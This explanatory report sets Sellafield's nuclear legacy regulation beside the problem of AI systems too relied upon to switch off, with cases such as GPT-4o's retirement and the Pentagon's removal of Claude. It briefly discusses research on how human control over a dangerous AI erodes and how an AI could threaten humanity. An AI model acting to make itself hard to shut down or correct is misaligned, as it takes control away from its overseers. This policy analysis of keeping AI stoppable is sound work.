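# What the regulation of old nuclear sites suggests for overseeing AI systems that society depends on

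## What is a nuclear legacy site, and why can it not simply be shut down?

A nuclear legacy site is a place where early military or civil nuclear programmes left radioactive material in buildings that were not designed to be emptied. Britain's largest is Sellafield, which covers about two square miles of Cumbria, in north-west England. Some of its waste stores fall far below modern safety standards, and the authorities call the risk from them intolerable. They remain because closing them would not remove the waste inside.

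AI systems may come to pose a related problem. If hospitals, banks and governments build their work around a particular system and have no ready substitute, a regulator that finds the system unsafe may be unable to order it shut down without causing serious harm. Few authors have compared the two fields directly, so the lessons for AI are largely inferences from Sellafield, and they depend on exactly why Sellafield cannot simply be shut down.

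### Sellafield and the bodies around it

Sellafield began in the 1940s as a site for making nuclear weapons material. Its first reactors were the Windscale Piles, followed by Calder Hall, the world's first commercial nuclear power station. Decades of reprocessing followed, in which reusable uranium and plutonium were chemically separated from spent reactor fuel. McFadden (2020), in *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, attributes the site's later problems to haste: the country wanted nuclear capability quickly, and its engineers gave little thought to how the contents would be removed. A *legacy facility* is an old nuclear building that was built without a plan for emptying or dismantling it, still holds dangerous material, and falls short of modern standards.

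The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety and security regulator, says Sellafield manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) that the site held 81,000 cubic metres of radioactive waste in April 2022, 59% of the UK total. Sellafield also holds all of the country's civil plutonium.

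Much of the worst danger is in four buildings from the 1950s and 1960s, known at the site as the legacy ponds and silos. The ponds are large pools for spent fuel, and the silos are concrete bins for solid waste. One pond now poses less risk because workers had removed most of its fuel by March 2016. The other pond and both silos still count as intolerable risks. In April 2025, Sellafield Ltd (2025), which runs the site, announced that it was routinely retrieving waste from all four buildings for the first time.

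Sellafield Ltd holds the nuclear site licence, which makes it the *licensee*, the company legally responsible for safety there. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body set up in 2005, owns Sellafield Ltd and pays for the clean-up. Private contractors managed the site for the NDA until 2016. Most of the NDA's money comes from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, under settlements agreed with the Treasury. In 2023–24 the NDA spent £2.7 billion at Sellafield, and the site earned £0.8 billion. The NDA expects the last building to be demolished in 2125.

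ONR, the successor to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, regulates the safety and security of this work, and the Environment Agency regulates discharges to land and water. The state owns, funds and regulates the operator through separate bodies. ONR guards its independence but has no part in deciding how much money the clean-up gets, as its chair, Nicola Crauford, explained in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025).

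### Licences, safety cases and degrees of risk

Nobody in Britain may operate a nuclear installation without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Each licence carries 36 standard conditions. Breaking one is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine or prison, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), in which ONR explains how it makes decisions.

Most of the conditions set goals and leave the method to the licensee. A typical condition requires the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety and then produce evidence that they work. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Lords committee in July 2025 that most nuclear regulators elsewhere prescribe methods instead. Setting goals is particularly useful at legacy facilities. No rulebook exists for emptying a silo from 1952, so somebody has to invent the method, and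 the people who work in the building know it best.

The licensee presents this evidence in a *safety case*, which Condition 23 of the licence requires. It is a structured argument that a facility or activity is safe enough for a stated use. It also sets the limits within which staff must work, such as the highest oxygen level they may allow inside a silo. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess the case, and the licensee must get ONR's agreement before taking certain major steps. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft that ONR has put out for consultation, cautions that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe. People still have to do what the case requires.

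The law requires the licensee to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as a tonne of radioactive metal. *Risk* is the probability that it does, judged together with how bad the harm would be. The licensee must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when these would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The courts have never defined "grossly" in numbers, and ONR has no formula for it either. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, which comes from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. As an invented example, that factor would require a licensee to spend up to £10 million on a measure that prevented £1 million worth of expected harm. Being unable to afford the measure is not a defence on its own.

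Alongside the legal test, ONR sorts risks into three bands. For a member of the public, the boundaries run as follows.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | ONR's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Checks that the estimate is sound and seeks little more |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Tests whether the licensee has reduced the risk to ALARP |
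| Intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Presses for the fastest practicable reduction and considers closure |

The upper boundary for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year. For accidents that could kill a hundred people or more, ONR sets the upper boundary at 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site. A "tolerable" risk is one that people put up with for the sake of some benefit, on condition that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. ONR now often calls risks in the top band "unacceptable" rather than "intolerable".

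The ALARP duty is law and applies at every level of risk, whereas the bands are ONR's policy for deciding where to direct its attention, apart from a few radiation dose limits that have legal force. So a licensee breaks the law if it passes up a cheap improvement, even when its risk is tolerable, and may be within the law at an intolerable risk if it has done everything practicable. ONR accepts that old facilities may satisfy ALARP at higher risks than new ones.

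ONR's policy is to let a facility in the top band keep operating only if there is no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and the licensee has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the facility down. But it concedes that shutting down some facilities, such as stores that contain a large hazard, does not reduce the risk. The two Sellafield silos are the clearest examples.

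### Two silos

The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo is the most hazardous building at Sellafield. Magnox is a magnesium alloy that encased the uranium fuel in Britain's first generation of power reactors. Workers stripped off this casing before reprocessing the fuel and put the strippings, called swarf, into the silo. Builders put up the first part in the 1960s and extended the silo three times as it filled. It now has 22 compartments, each about 15 metres deep and large enough for six double-decker buses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Magnox Swarf Storage Silo* puts the contents at around 10,000 tonnes.

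Magnesium catches fire easily, so the swarf has to stay under water, which keeps it cool and away from the air. But as Sellafield Ltd explains in *What is the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo?*, a chemical process under water gives off hydrogen, an explosive gas that the ventilation has to carry away. Radioactivity has also passed from the metal into the water over the years, making the water hazardous too, and some of it is leaking into the ground. Staff have spent more than a decade drawing off the water for treatment and topping up the silo with fresh water.

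Sellafield Ltd can reach the waste only through the openings in the top that were used to put it in. It plans to use three 400-tonne machines, which move along rails from one compartment to the next and lower a grab into the waste. The first machine began work in April 2022. By October 2025 Sellafield Ltd had recovered 70 tonnes, less than 1% of the total by ONR's figure.

The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo is smaller and older. Its designers modelled it on a grain silo. It is a concrete box 29 metres long, 10 metres wide and 18 metres high, with six tall compartments inside. It opened in 1952 to take the casing from the Windscale Piles' fuel, and later took Magnox casing too. Sellafield Ltd's case study *The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo* calls the building a "locked vault" because it had no means of getting anything out. Pipelines and other sensitive buildings closely surround it.

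This silo is dry. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to commence active commissioning of the Pile Fuel Cladding Silos* (2022), an inspector lists its contents as graphite, magnesium and aluminium swarf, and organic material, though nobody knows the exact mixture. Some of this waste could ignite by itself on contact with oxygen or water. For more than forty years it sat in ordinary air. In the 1990s, computer modelling put the fire risk in the intolerable band, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield inspection ID 52977* (2025). Since the late 1990s, the operators have continuously fed argon into the building. Argon is an inert gas that pushes out the oxygen a fire would need, but it can also suffocate workers who breathe too much of it.

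The argon supply has kept the silo from burning, but ONR does not consider it a permanent solution. The method relies on an ageing structure to hold the gas in, and a large fire could spread radioactive material well beyond the site. The only way to end the danger is to move the waste into a modern store.

The two silos hold much the same kind of metal, but water prevents a fire in the swarf silo and might start one in the cladding silo. Both depend on the daily work of people and equipment to stay safe, so neither can safely be left unattended.

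Both silos have already stopped receiving waste, the cladding silo in 1972 and the swarf silo in June 2000. A closure order today could stop only the ventilation, the gas supply and the monitoring, which keep the hazard in check. A silo full of swarf has no equivalent of a power reactor's control rods, which can stop the chain reaction. Finnerty told the Lords committee that if a cyber-attack disrupted a reactor's other systems, the rods would drop into the core and shut it down. The fuel would still need cooling afterwards.

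Under British law, closing a nuclear site does not end the licensee's responsibility for it. The site licence carries a "period of responsibility", which under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's policy lasts until the radioactivity left on the site poses the most exposed person a risk of death below one in a million a year. Staff shortages can also increase the danger. The National Audit Office found that they were increasingly leading Sellafield to shut buildings down, with consequences for safety.

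### Three reasons why a system may be impossible to stop

"It cannot be shut down" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. Documents from ONR and Sellafield Ltd help to show which meanings apply, although ONR does not make these distinctions itself.

Sometimes the *hazard outlasts the operation*, so stopping work is not enough and someone has to remove the hazard or make it harmless. The ponds and silos are clear examples.

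Sometimes *people need the service*. The system could technically be stopped safely, but those who rely on it would suffer, and the remedy is to build a substitute first. The two silos no longer provide a service to anyone, but another plant on the site does. According to *The Fuel Handling Plant*, a case study on the UK government's website, that plant takes in used fuel from reactors run by the energy company EDF so that they can keep generating electricity.

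Facilities within a site also depend on each other. Sellafield's laboratory for testing radioactive samples is more than 70 years old and in extremely poor condition, yet workers need its results to remove waste safely and to store plutonium. The National Audit Office reports that Sellafield recognised only in late 2023 that it had no coherent plan for continuing this testing. Such a building is hard to close because closing it would slow the removal of worse hazards nearby. Where a facility performs a safety function that nothing else can, ONR expects the licensee to assess in its periodic reviews how long the facility will last and how long a replacement would take to build.

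In other cases *nobody holds an effective switch*, meaning that no single person or body can stop the system, as with software that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines. The remedy, if there is one, is to gain control. Sellafield does not have this problem. One company controls the site, one public body owns the company, and ONR has legal power to forbid an activity there. They have the power to stop operations at the silos, but there is no safe way to shut the silos down.

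Confusing these reasons leads to the wrong remedy. Stronger powers to order a shutdown would help where nobody has the authority to order one, but they would not help with the swarf silo. A substitute for the old laboratory would end the site's dependence on it, but the silo waste would still need a place to be stored and a way to be moved there.

### Doing nothing, rushing in and controlled intervention

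Removing the waste means opening the buildings, which is dangerous. McFadden, who was working at ONR when he wrote his paper, draws the options as three lines on a graph of risk against time. If nothing is done, the risk starts fairly low and climbs as the building decays, until it enters the intolerable band. A rushed intervention removes the waste soonest, but it raises the risk so much that it too probably becomes intolerable. In a controlled intervention, the risk rises less and then falls to a low level. The graph has no numbers, and McFadden warns that in practice the edge of the intolerable band is a matter of judgement.

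ONR's 2024 framework makes the same comparison in words, between "no action" and "taking action". It adds that as a building decays, the ways of removing and treating the waste become fewer and more complicated. A licensee that waits for a better time to act may therefore have already missed it. Finnerty told the Lords committee more bluntly that at the ponds and silos "doing nothing is not acceptable".

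A small job in the cladding silo shows what a controlled intervention involves. Large steel plates that had once steered falling waste into the compartments blocked the path of the retrieval crane, and engineers decided to cut them up with a high-pressure water jet. Good practice is normally to keep water away from that waste, because the two can react to produce hydrogen. But waiting for a better cutting tool would have meant a long delay in a decaying building. Sellafield Ltd went ahead, closely monitoring how much water went in and sampling the air for hydrogen, so that the gas stayed below the level at which it could ignite.

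The larger decision came in February 2022, when an ONR inspector recommended letting Sellafield Ltd open the silo and begin retrieval. The inspector said this would raise the risk, but argued that the increase was under control and that the long-term reduction would outweigh it. Sellafield Ltd would also begin with one of the six compartments and learn from that before starting on the others.

Regulators have not always reasoned this way. McFadden says that a failure to accept that risk had to rise for a while used to lead to inaction, and the buildings kept getting worse. He was defending ONR's newer approach, so his account of the old one deserves some caution. Still, the arithmetic makes it easy to see how a careful regulator could make this mistake.

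The figures in this example are invented. If the waste is left in an old building, the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and grows by 10% a year as the structure decays. Controlled retrieval takes ten years, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Rushed retrieval takes three years, with a 1 in 200 chance each year. After either retrieval, the waste is in a modern store and the chance falls to 1 in a million a year. The table shows the chance of at least one accident by the end of each period.

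| Invented example | Doing nothing | Controlled retrieval | Rushed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 0.06% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| After 10 years | 0.16% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| After 19 years | 0.51% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| After 40 years | 4.3% | 0.50% | 1.5% |

Because the yearly chances are so small, adding them up gives nearly the right total. For doing nothing, the sum after *n* years is 0.0001 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.1. It reaches the 0.5% risk of retrieval when 1.1ⁿ equals 6, at about 18.8 years. From year 19 onwards, doing nothing carries the higher total risk, and the gap widens quickly.

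Whether it seems safer to retrieve the waste or leave it in the same building depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. A regulator who looked only five years ahead would judge retrieval four times as dangerous as leaving the waste alone, and would forbid it. Over forty years, the regulator would judge leaving it alone more than eight times as dangerous as retrieval.

A fixed yearly limit leads to the same mistake. Suppose the invented figures were the most exposed neighbour's risk of death. If nothing were done, the risk would start exactly at ONR's upper boundary of 1 in 10,000, while retrieval would keep it at five times that boundary for a decade. A regulator that enforced the boundary mechanically would block retrieval in year one, and the risk from the untouched building would exceed the boundary in year two. ONR therefore allows itself to decide case by case whether to approve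 work at legacy facilities that temporarily exceeds its own risk limits, provided those limits are set by policy, not law.

The table also shows that even the rushed retrieval carries less risk than doing nothing over forty years. The objection to rushing is that a controlled retrieval achieves the same result at a third of the risk. Waiting also adds risk. If the licensee postponed the controlled retrieval by ten years, the total risk would be about 0.66%, even on the generous assumption that the work had become no harder.

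The result of this kind of sum depends almost entirely on how fast the building is decaying. If the risk of doing nothing grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, the lines would cross in year 26. If it did not grow at all, they would cross after about half a century, and waiting for better tools might be reasonable. At the real silos that rate is uncertain, and McFadden concedes that engineers find it hard to say how long the cladding silo can keep operating safely. A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. The risk of retrieval falls most heavily on the workers who do it now, while the risk of inaction falls on whoever is living and working nearby in thirty years.

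Partly for these reasons, ONR's 2026 draft limits the argument. A licensee may not justify a period of higher risk just because it will be short, or by averaging the risk over a longer period. It should weigh risks to workers against risks to the public, and present risks against future ones, and it needs a way to regain control if the work goes wrong. Under the draft, inspectors should also be wary of a licensee that keeps extending the period because it has not finished the job. In the invented example, a retrieval that overran from ten years to twenty would double its total risk to 1%, and doing nothing would carry a lower total risk until year 26.

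## When does an AI system become too relied upon to switch off?

A silo full of radioactive swarf stays dangerous long after people stop using it. The supplier of a commercial AI system, by contrast, can usually switch it off in minutes without creating a physical hazard at the data centre, but the people who depended on it may come to harm. An *entrenched AI system* is a deployed AI system whose withdrawal would cause serious harm or disruption because people and organisations rely on it and lack a ready substitute.

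A system can be popular without being entrenched. Millions of people could lose a chatbot and suffer only inconvenience, while a little-known scheduling model at one ambulance service might be impossible to withdraw safely. Much also depends on what the withdrawal covers.

### A version, a supplier or AI as a whole

A supplier may retire one *version* of a model while offering a newer one. A government or customer may exclude one *supplier*, so that everything built on its models has to move to a competitor's. If every available model has the same fault, people may have to stop using AI *as a class*, and human staff or older software must then take over the work.

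Switching off a faulty AI system can cause more harm than leaving it running. In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals uses an AI system to pick out urgent scans, and a fault in the system causes one serious injury a week. Without the system, the queue grows and the delays cause four serious injuries a week.

| Where the fault lies | Time to get a substitute working | Injuries if the system stops at once | Injuries if it runs until the substitute is ready |
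|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 week | 4 | 1 |
| One supplier's models | 26 weeks | 104 | 26 |
| Every available model | 5 years | 1,040 | 260 |

In every row, stopping at once causes four times as many injuries as leaving the system running, because the delays do more harm than the fault. If the fault caused five injuries a week instead of one, stopping at once would be better in every row. The waiting time therefore affects how many people are injured, but not which choice is better. A cautious regulator dealing with a single faulty version could order an immediate stop and accept three extra injuries in return for certainty. If every model has the fault, the better option is to leave the system running, even though it will injure 260 people.

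The example is optimistic in assuming that somebody is building the substitute. If the hospitals carry on as before, the five years never begin. It is pessimistic in assuming that delays go on causing four injuries a week, because in practice staff would find ways to cope.

### How dependence builds up

People who rely on an AI system can lose skills, or never acquire them. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to do without large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for four working days. All ten said the models had held back their skills. A junior developer reported being unable to "even catch a bug". Others put tasks off until the study ended, worked overtime or sent emails in rougher English than usual. Some asked other people for help, and two of them found that help more useful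 than the models.

The researchers picked these people for their dependence, so they do not represent ordinary workers. But the study may also understate the problem, because one student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss with a tipping point. Past a certain level of AI capability, a society that has handed over a skill completely cannot recover it through policy alone if the AI later disappears. In this model, a perfectly reliable system leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. The model explains how a small improvement in AI could have a sudden effect on human skills, but it does not measure how close any real profession is to the tipping point.

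Software and procedures also come to fit one model. Staff write prompts for it, programmers connect other software to it, and security officials certify the combination. The model itself may be the easiest part to change. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

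A substitute helps little if it fails at the same time as the original. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other firms, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT and had a fallback that also ran through Cloudflare could have lost both. Competing models may also share a weakness, and a second supplier would not protect against it.

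Some people will also want to keep the system running. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a briefing at the UK Foreign Office, points out that whatever a shutdown would damage is valuable to someone, who therefore has a reason to resist it. What they stand to lose may be a livelihood or only a comfort. The essay predicts that emotional dependence will create perhaps as much pressure against unplugging AI as economic dependence does. Suppliers have an interest in keeping their customers, and governments have interests too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, expect growing economic and strategic incentives to put AI into critical settings, including some in defence and government.

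Copying can also make a model hard to switch off. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. These *open-weight* models keep working whatever their developer later decides. That protects users against losing their supplier, but it also means nobody can recall the model.

### Is lock-in already happening?

In the position paper *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI safety research has neglected the danger of depending on AI. It has concentrated instead on making systems produce the outputs people want and on regulating social effects such as unemployment. They argue that excessive reliance erodes people's skills and leaves them less able to function independently, so an outage, a compromised system or a geopolitical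 conflict could cause widespread failure. They see this dependence emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and want each to prepare before it becomes irreversible.

They support this with detailed scenarios, ranging from one person's fading skills to failures of national infrastructure. Scenarios are a good way to find weak points, but the claim that the process is "in progress" is about the present, and scenarios cannot show how far it has gone.

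*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers an explanation for why people might keep running a dangerous system that they have the power to stop. An off switch works if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can stop those components without creating a greater hazard. The last condition may fail once finance, medicine or logistics depends on the system. An organisation can then find it harder and harder to use the switch, even though it still has the legal authority and physical access to do so.

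Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that determine the practical ability to intervene. Four are whether the people in charge can locate the dangerous process, observe it, act with authority and isolate it. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback exists. They attach no numbers to these, so the list can be used as a set of questions but not to calculate a score. It shows that control can weaken even when the law and the hardware stay the same. They do not think this is inevitable, since fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make a stop less disruptive.

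The opposing view is that competition makes AI systems unusually easy to replace. Several companies sell models of similar ability, most of which accept instructions in plain English, and the companies retire old models quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, at most about seven months after its release. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes an industry view that users now switch between tools so easily that they care more about reliability than about having the best model.

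This argument is strong for versions and fairly good for suppliers, but it does not address dependence on AI in general. Easy switching may even deepen that dependence, because a customer who can always find another model has little reason to keep a way of working without one. In a small example from Oh and colleagues' diary study, participants who wanted a second opinion preferred to switch to another AI service, for instance from ChatGPT to Grok, rather than ask a person.

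### What outages and a ban have shown

Outages give the best measurements of what people lose when AI becomes unavailable. Singapore Management University describes research which found that US share trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages in 2023. The researchers checked news reports to make sure that no other service had failed at the same times. For comparison, earlier research found that trading fell by 3 to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers.

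The drop in trading was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest it. This is good evidence of reliance but not of entrenchment, because trading a little less for a few hours does no serious harm.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is a closer parallel to a closure order. It allowed economists to compare Italian software developers with developers elsewhere. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity by 6.4%. An earlier study of the same ban found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output in the short period it covered, and less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. By either estimate, Italian developers worked much as before after the government cut off the best-known AI service.

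Both sets of results date from 2023, when people mostly used chatbots to answer questions and few had handed whole tasks to AI agents. More recent figures mainly count complaints. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Downdetector, a website where users report faults, received 314,996 complaints about Anthropic's AI model Claude in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's typical daily count fell by nearly half, although its largest outage, on 2 December 2025, drew about 68,000 reports. These numbers depend on how many people use a service and how often it fails, and they don't show whether anyone was harmed.

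### GPT-4o: a version that came back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after an outcry from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

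OpenAI says it used feedback from GPT-4o users to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding ways to adjust how friendly the model sounded. In January 2026 it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and on 13 February it permanently removed the model from ChatGPT. TechRadar reported that users were angry again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

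OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o lasted a day, and the whole process took about six months. The company could have withdrawn the model at any point, but it held back because customers were attached to the model and it wanted to keep those customers. It succeeded after building a substitute that more of them would accept. On this evidence, GPT-4o does not meet the definition of an entrenched system, because a substitute was available from the start and the reported losses were mostly of comfort and convenience. Still, the case shows how quickly a supplier may retreat even when the losses are modest.

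The retirement was also only partial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its app but kept it available through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model, so products built on GPT-4o could keep running.

### Claude in the US military: a supplier that took six months to remove

Anthropic announced a $200 million US defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. Early in 2026 the company and the Pentagon came into dispute over the contract's terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses connected with the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for all lawful purposes.

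In late February the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that would bar the military and its contractors from using Claude. It had also threatened to force the company to drop its conditions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security (Defense One, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the Pentagon's reasoning, but a system can be both a security risk and essential to national security.

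Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label on 3 March and allowed six months for the phase-out. A Reuters report in Air Force Times described the obstacles. Palantir's Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, contained prompts and automated workflows built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers would lose the agents they had made for sifting data. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Others were deliberately slow to make the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay it in the hope that the two sides would settle. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile the military went on using Claude, which had already supported its operations in the war with Iran.

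The transition went faster than the contractor feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that it was about 90% complete. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, which was slightly late because the six months had run out a week earlier. Michael had reason to present the change as a success, and he also claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. The 90% figure does not measure the effects of the disruption. Later in September, Anthropic lost its court challenge, disappointing those who had been waiting for Claude's return (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

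In March, Claude was plausibly entrenched among the analysts and developers who worked with it, since the Pentagon called its supplier a security risk but still allowed six months to stop using it. By September, Claude was largely no longer entrenched. The Pentagon had advantages that a regulator of private companies would lack, because it was the customer, could give its own staff orders, and had several willing suppliers to turn to.

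Meanwhile, the military was becoming more dependent on AI in general. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon needed several. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

### Chinese open-weight models: copies that nobody can recall

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report warned that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for tasks such as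 customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

In their report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee base their warning about years of work and billions of dollars on the case of telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen estimate that replacing products derived from AI models "can take months of work". This lower estimate deserves some weight because they were arguing for restrictions and had no obvious reason to make the task sound easy. It is also in line with the Pentagon's experience.

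Finding the models is the harder task. A phone mast stays where engineers put it, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers may never learn where the model came from. The report's first finding is that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track, and the report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

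A company that knows it is using such a model could therefore probably remove it in a matter of months, provided that an affordable alternative exists. The committees doubt that one does, because they found no American open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. A government that wanted to remove every copy would need longer, and could not reliably tell when it had finished.

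## What can a regulator do when closure is not a usable threat?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has the legal power to direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on its site. That power is useless at the swarf silo, where nothing can safely be switched off. ONR's *leverage* there, meaning its practical ability to change what the operator does, has to come from something other than the threat of closure. The same would be true of a regulator dealing with the supplier of an entrenched AI system.

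### From advice to prosecution

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) *Enforcement Management Model* guides how inspectors respond to a breach. The mildest response is *regulatory advice*, given in person or in writing. In an *enforcement letter*, which is firmer, ONR tells the licensee which legal duty it has broken and when ONR expects it to comply. Ignoring the letter is not an offence, but it makes a stronger response likely. *Notices, directions and licence powers* are binding. For example, a company commits an offence if it misses the deadline in an improvement notice for correcting a breach. ONR can also *prosecute* in England and Wales, and recommend prosecution in Scotland.

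The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2020) says there is no hierarchy among these powers, so inspectors don't have to use them in order, and ONR may prosecute without a prior warning. If an activity threatens serious injury, an inspector can stop it immediately with a prohibition notice, or defer the notice if a sudden stop would create further risks, as it might in a chemical plant.

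To choose a response, the inspector first judges how bad the harm is or could be (minor, significant or serious) and how good the controls are (acceptable, weakened or absent). Together these give a risk level. Serious harm with weakened controls counts as "substantial", and serious harm with absent controls as "extreme".

The inspector then asks how clearly the rules specified what the licensee had to do. A *defined* standard states the exact requirement, such as the rule that a site's nuclear safety committee must have at least seven members. An *established* standard sets a clear goal but leaves the method open, as most licence conditions do. An *interpretive* standard only gives examples. A licensee has less excuse for missing a clearer standard, so the starting point for enforcement is stronger.

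| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Binding notice or direction; consider prosecution | Binding notice or direction; consider prosecution | Binding notice or direction |
| Substantial | Binding notice or direction | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

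The inspector can then raise the result if the licensee has a poor record, and can raise or lower it for wider considerations, such as when delaying one activity would increase the risk somewhere else.

A senior ONR manager may also choose a response below the starting point. The guidance allows this, for example, when a site is already under special regulatory attention and has its own enforcement strategy, or when several formal actions at once might get in the way of an effort to improve. The manager has to justify the decision in writing, and a separate senior specialist normally checks it. The exception is sensible, but it means some of the most hazardous sites in the country can receive milder enforcement than the table suggests.

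### A leak that broke the rules and then met them

In the 1970s, workers digging the foundations for the swarf silo's first extension found high levels of radioactivity around the base of the original building. Contaminated water was escaping, probably through cracks that formed when heat from the corroding metal strained the concrete. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR’s Regulatory Position on MSSS Original Building Leak to Ground* records that the silo's water losses, normally about 5 cubic metres a month, rose to as much as 3 cubic metres a day.

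ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, found no present danger. It decided that trying to stop the leak would not be justified, because the possible repairs were difficult and might weaken the structure. Instead it told British Nuclear Fuels, which then ran the site, to develop a way of removing the waste. Over the decade the losses fell back to their old level, probably because sludge had plugged the cracks. Retrieval did not begin until April 2022, and started in a newer part of the silo.

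By then the original building was leaking again. Water losses rose above the usual level in July 2019 and had reached about 1.3 cubic metres a day by that November, when Sellafield Ltd formally reported a suspected leak. By April 2021 they were around 2.4 cubic metres a day. In the first 14 months, 514 cubic metres of contaminated water went into the ground, according to the Environment Agency's *Permitting decision*. That water carried about 17 times as much radioactive caesium as the whole site discharged into the sea over the same period. But the caesium moves very slowly through soil, so the leak posed no immediate danger to workers or the public.

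Licence Condition 34 requires the licensee to contain radioactive material, "so far as is reasonably practicable", so that it cannot leak, and to ensure that any leak is detected, investigated and reported. ONR investigated and concluded that Sellafield Ltd had broken the containment duty. In 2020 it sent the company an enforcement letter. ONR's current table lists this as the usual response to a substantial risk under a licence condition.

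The letter required the company to complete ten actions that ONR had already set:

- Four concerned the leak itself. Sellafield Ltd had to establish what was escaping and from where, trace the routes it could take through the ground, assess whom it could affect, and monitor it properly.
- Two concerned the building: whether it could withstand a much larger leak, and how the company was managing its ageing concrete.
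- Two concerned remedies. The company had to evaluate ways of stopping or limiting the leak, and take the leak into account in deciding the order in which to empty the compartments.
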